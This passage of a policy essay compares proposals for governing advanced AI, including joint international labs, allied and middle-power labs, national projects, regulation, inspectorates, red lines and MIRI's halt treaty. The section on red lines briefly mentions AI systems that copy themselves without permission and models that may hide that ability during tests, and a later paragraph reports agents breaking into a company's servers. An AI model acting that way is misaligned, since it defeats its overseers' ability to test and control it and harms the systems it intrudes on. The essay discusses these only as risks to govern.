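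These terms are meant to make the plan acceptable to the US government, and Forethought calls the plan unusually feasible for an international AGI project. The United States would gain money, researchers and a secure supply of chips while keeping most of the control. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build their own project. MacAskill thinks the United States would concede more if its leaders expected an intelligence explosion. That is plausible, but leaders who expected one would also see more value in winning alone and less time to negotiate. He thinks leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity, in which case sharing costs would be the better argument for a joint project.

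### Labs that would start alongside the companies

Belfield's plan for an American-led alliance would put off the question of exclusivity. He divides it into five stages:

1. Allied governments and companies agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a data centre and trains one frontier model as a model of good practice.
3. If that goes well, it trains a larger one, and repeats the decision every year or two.
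4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, which draws in the remaining private and national projects without a ban.
5. Rival states receive evidence about the project and perhaps inspect it.

The stages let governments stop after a failure without having committed everything at the start. Governments would also need cooperation only from the few companies that make advanced chips, all of which are in allied countries. But limiting chip sales would not affect the chips that AI companies already own. If recent trends continue, those chips could train more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

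Belfield ranks the alliance, a corporate project and an American national project on seven properties. The alliance comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostility between states, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. It comes second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. The corporate project comes first on feasibility but last on legitimacy, security and safety. Adding up the ranks would be misleading, though the alliance would easily win, because the properties overlap and the alliance's other merits depend on governments agreeing to found it. Belfield presents the ranking as a contribution to an open debate.

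MacAskill would give allies votes, whereas Belfield expects the US government to consult its partners and then decide for itself, because it would not accept being outvoted. He thinks allies could still restrain it by objecting or leaving. Their threat to leave would be credible while the project needed Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, but weaker once the data centres were built in the United States under American guard, as Belfield proposes.

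The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a lab for states that don't want to depend on either the United States or China. It would not interfere with other developers. The Initiative argues that if these states rely on foreign models, the supplier can cut them off, and if they avoid those models, their economies and armies fall behind. Open-weight models only partly solve this problem, because their developers restrict some uses and governments may stop the release of the most capable ones.

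The plan would have a few core sites, distributed computing and managers with enough independence to act quickly. The obstacle is scale, because in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The EU's five planned "Gigafactories" are each supposed to have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, the five sites would bring Europe to nearly half of what the United States had in 2025.

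Talent looks more promising. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for American companies years ago, and the lab would have to persuade them to return. The lab would also depend on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges in a note. The United States could therefore stop the lab by refusing to sell them, and either of the US-led projects might give it a reason to refuse.

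Public AI (2025) proposes a similar lab, with private partners, as an "Airbus for AI". The example is encouraging because European governments built a company that overtook its American rival, but Airbus, founded in 1970, did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A lab that never reached the frontier might still train researchers and help its members use AI in public services.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Other frontier training | Enforcement |
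| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Member states, by rules not yet written | Banned | Cloud providers, chip tracking, export controls |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | Votes by shareholding, 52% for the US | Only with the project's approval | Chip sales and AI-related trade |
| Belfield's alliance | The US, its allies and companies | The US government, after consultation | Continues, then runs short of chips | Priority in chip sales |
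| Middle-power lab | States outside the US and China | Members, through independent managers | Continues | None |

Of these designs, only MAGIC might have China as a founder, because the United States and China could lead it together. Goldstein and Salib's lab would make the two countries equal partners. Belfield rejects such a partnership as neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage.

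### Companies under stronger rules

Regulation keeps several companies that can check one another's claims, and their investors still pay most of the costs. Governments can start with national laws. Bostrom would add foreign shareholders, but regulation can work without them.

Belfield describes how light rules could become strict ones. A company that now tells the government about a large training run would later have to submit a safety case, as the operators of nuclear power stations do. A safety case is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators could eventually refuse to allow the run. Independent testers would examine the model during training and before release, and auditors would check how the largest data centres used their chips. A company that refused to cooperate would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

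These measures would cover models already under development, which no joint lab could cover in its first years. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that only a distributed network of institutions can respond to the pace of AI, and they would expand such networks instead of consolidating governance in one place. Networks are quicker to set up because each member can act without waiting for the others, but a state that disagrees with the rest can ignore them.

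National rules do not bind foreign competitors, so a government may relax them when it fears falling behind. Security is another problem. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Protection against a hostile state starts at the fourth. Governments could require that protection and help pay for it, but staff might have to give up personal devices at work, accept intrusive background checks and work in windowless rooms. Companies are unlikely to accept these conditions unless their competitors have to as well.

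### A national project

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. A government that expects a dangerous rival to build AGI soon has good reasons to prefer a national programme. Such a programme needs no treaty, the government can order companies to cooperate, and a single chain of command can vet everyone with access. MacAskill lists bureaucracy and weaker security among the likely drawbacks of an international project. Its better voting rules would be worthless if bureaucracy let a rival overtake it.

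Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that sees itself losing may attack before the leading country finishes. A country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. If it builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, a few people in its government will hold enough power to threaten its democracy.

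They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, in which holding back pays only if the other side does too. For one country, let *R* be the value of both holding back, *T* the value of racing while the other holds back, *P* the value of both racing and *S* the value of being the only one to hold back. If it believes that the other will hold back with probability *p*, it should do the same when

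p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

Suppose, for illustration, that a country values both sides holding back at 10, winning the race at 8, both sides racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If winning is worth only 4, because the winner might lose control of its AI, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. If winning is worth more than 10, the country should race however much it trusts the other. The argument for holding back should therefore persuade a leader who takes the dangers of winning seriously, but not one who thinks American engineers will solve them in time.

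*The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong case against an all-out race, but little of it supports a joint lab in particular, because inspections or a halt could also supply the missing trust. An American-led alliance that excluded China would still be racing against it, with more countries on one side. Belfield replies that such an alliance would frighten China less than a national project would, because no single leader could secretly launch a surprise attack without first persuading allies and companies. That advantage is real but depends on the allies knowing what the project is doing.

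### Inspectors, red lines and the charge of distraction

An international inspectorate would leave companies and governments to build AI within shared limits. Belfield's version, modelled on the IAEA, would promote access to AI and check that states kept the rules. It would begin with safety tests by national institutes, then agree on common standards, and only later inspect data centres. A separate agreement would allow exports of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had certified. AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because many steps in its supply chain have at most three manufacturers, whereas each item of equipment covered by the nuclear suppliers' export rules has between 6 and 59.

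Red lines would specify what no developer may do. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. They and others have proposed banning AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Red lines leave most AI untouched, so more states might accept them than would accept a general limit on training. But compliance is hard to test. A ban on connecting AI to nuclear weapons applies to military systems that states keep secret, and a model that doesn't copy itself in a test may still be able to.

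Belfield also describes chips that would give several states joint control over AI without a joint lab. The chips would start a large training run only with a cryptographic signature from every participating government. The company would keep its staff and data centre, but each government would have a veto. Manufacturers still have to develop this hardware, and a veto would let one government block its rivals' harmless work. But if the hardware worked, it would provide some of the shared control that advocates of a joint lab want, with less disruption.

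Some critics think a "CERN for AI" would distract governments from such limits. Leaders can announce and fund a research centre, then claim to have acted, without telling any company to stop anything. Negotiators have limited time, and spending years on where to put a laboratory would leave them less of it to agree on inspections. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could do more than one lab alone by obtaining access to many companies' models and comparing their safety. But it doubts how much companies' voluntary promises of access will mean without regulation. On that reasoning, enforceable rules have to come first, because without them the centre may have little to study.

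Frazier recommends the opposite order, with research before regulation. He argues that AI is at too early a stage to regulate and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting its risks. His argument was more persuasive when he made it in 2024. By late 2026, agents had broken into a company's servers and models had met OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber risk, so governments knew enough to write some rules.

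The objection that a joint lab is a distraction is strong against a research institute or a lab for middle powers, since neither would put limits on anyone else. It does not apply to MAGIC, whose main purpose is to impose a limit, and largely does not apply to Intelsat for AGI. The objection to those two proposals is that governments could enforce the limit without building the lab.

### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

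The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, wants states to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Under its proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and required developers to report smaller ones. States would track AI chips, monitor large clusters of them, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence or help someone evade the treaty. People could keep using existing models.

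The case for a halt is that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people. A joint lab would face the same problem, while stopping would remove the immediate danger. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and governments do not usually permit other technologies at anything like that level of risk. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

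A halt would also have large drawbacks. It would delay medical and economic gains for as long as it lasted, and cheating would become more valuable as existing models fell further behind what was possible. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden research as well as forbidden training, and research can take place in a small office. MIRI itself acknowledges that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty. A halt limited to larger training runs would be easier to check but offer less protection as algorithms improved.

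### How the options handle the six differences

The ratings in the table are judgements. They apply to each option once governments have set it up, except in the row on speed. "Inspectorate" includes red lines, and "allied lab" covers both US-led designs.

| Difference, and what the option has to do | Exclusive lab | Allied lab | Middle-power lab | National project | Regulated companies | Inspectorate | Halt treaty |
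| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed: start within about two years | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Dual use: reduce rivals' military fears | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Copying: stop dangerous models spreading | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Verification: work with today's methods | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
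| Ownership: avoid displacing private owners | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Danger: prevent loss of control | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Danger: prevent concentration of power | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |

The options that would do most to limit military rivalry, copying and loss of control are also the slowest to set up and the hardest to verify. They work by stopping other people's work, which requires their consent, compensation and proof that the work has stopped. Adding up each option's scores would hide this trade-off. A government that expects catastrophe within two years should care mainly about what can start in time, while one that expects superintelligence in twenty has time to prepare something stronger.

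Several ratings are debatable, including the allied lab's "fair" on dual use. It gets "fair" because, as Belfield argues, China would probably fear it less than an American national project. But China might find it more threatening than today's separate companies, since it would combine the West's resources and deny China chips. A reader who thinks the second effect is larger would rate the lab "poor".

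A national project rates "fair" on copying because government guards could protect its weights better than a company can, but it would have no influence abroad. Similar capabilities would still spread if foreign developers kept publishing models about half a year behind.

The middle-power lab rates "poor" on loss of control because it adds another frontier developer. Its backers would reply that it would specialise in reliable AI and push others to compete on safety. If it stayed well behind the frontier, it would add little danger but probably also have little influence on the leading developers.

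The exclusive lab and the halt treaty differ in only one row of the table. Until MAGIC had a proof of safety, it would in effect be a halt treaty with a laboratory attached. The laboratory could study the most capable models and reward states for joining, but it would also keep the people, chips and methods for building superintelligence in one place, under managers who might come to want results. Whether to include the laboratory depends largely on how much safety research requires frontier models, which researchers dispute.

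The exclusive lab's "Good" rating on loss of control also depends on the lab being careful. A reader who doubts that it would be, given the failures inside NASA and OpenAI, might prefer an inspectorate that checks several laboratories.

### What governments and companies have accepted

No government has agreed to any of the exclusive designs. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, covering internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is a weak form of company regulation, with no legal force and no foreign members, and it does not stop any company from training a model. Outside auditors could still be useful if governments later made audits compulsory, because the companies would already have let auditors in.

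The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons nine years later. Such a channel can help prevent an accident from becoming a war, but neither the United States nor China has offered to share models, chips or control of a lab.

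Observers disagree about the wider politics. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) claims that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers, even as they split into rival technology blocs. A month later, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, saw the two countries moving further apart. Both could be right, because governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should prevent it. The Baruch Plan failed over that kind of disagreement.

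China has proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts that body's membership rules with those of Western agreements such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, which ties membership to human rights and democracy. China's organisation would admit states whatever their political system and emphasise sovereignty and development. MacAskill's coalition of democracies follows the Western approach. A lab that included China from the start would need membership rules closer to China's, but the proposed organisation is meant to widen access to AI and set rules, not to be the only place that builds it.

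Some other heads of state also want limits, and in September 2026 they issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute responded by urging pressure on companies to immediately limit the use of AI to improve itself. A call for control fits regulation or an inspectorate at least as well as a joint lab.

Heads of AI companies have asked for international oversight since at least 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues counted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those calling for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators and coordination within the industry should lead to global cooperation. By the end of November he wanted the US government to be able to block training runs. These proposals would put the companies under outside oversight but leave them in business. A company that wanted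 to merge into a joint lab would have to ask its shareholders for much larger concessions.

Europe has gone furthest towards shared facilities. Besides the planned Gigafactories, it has the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, with 24,000 graphics chips, and was due to add Alice Recoque in France in 2026. In a think tank proposal that is not EU policy, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest building on these facilities with a research lab controlled by a board of governments from the EU and neighbouring states. Separate expert boards would oversee its mission and the release of its models, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join from the beginning. Researchers and companies will share the EU's data centres for their own projects. These centres could become the base for a middle-power lab, but member states would first have to agree on a common model to train and who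 would run the work.
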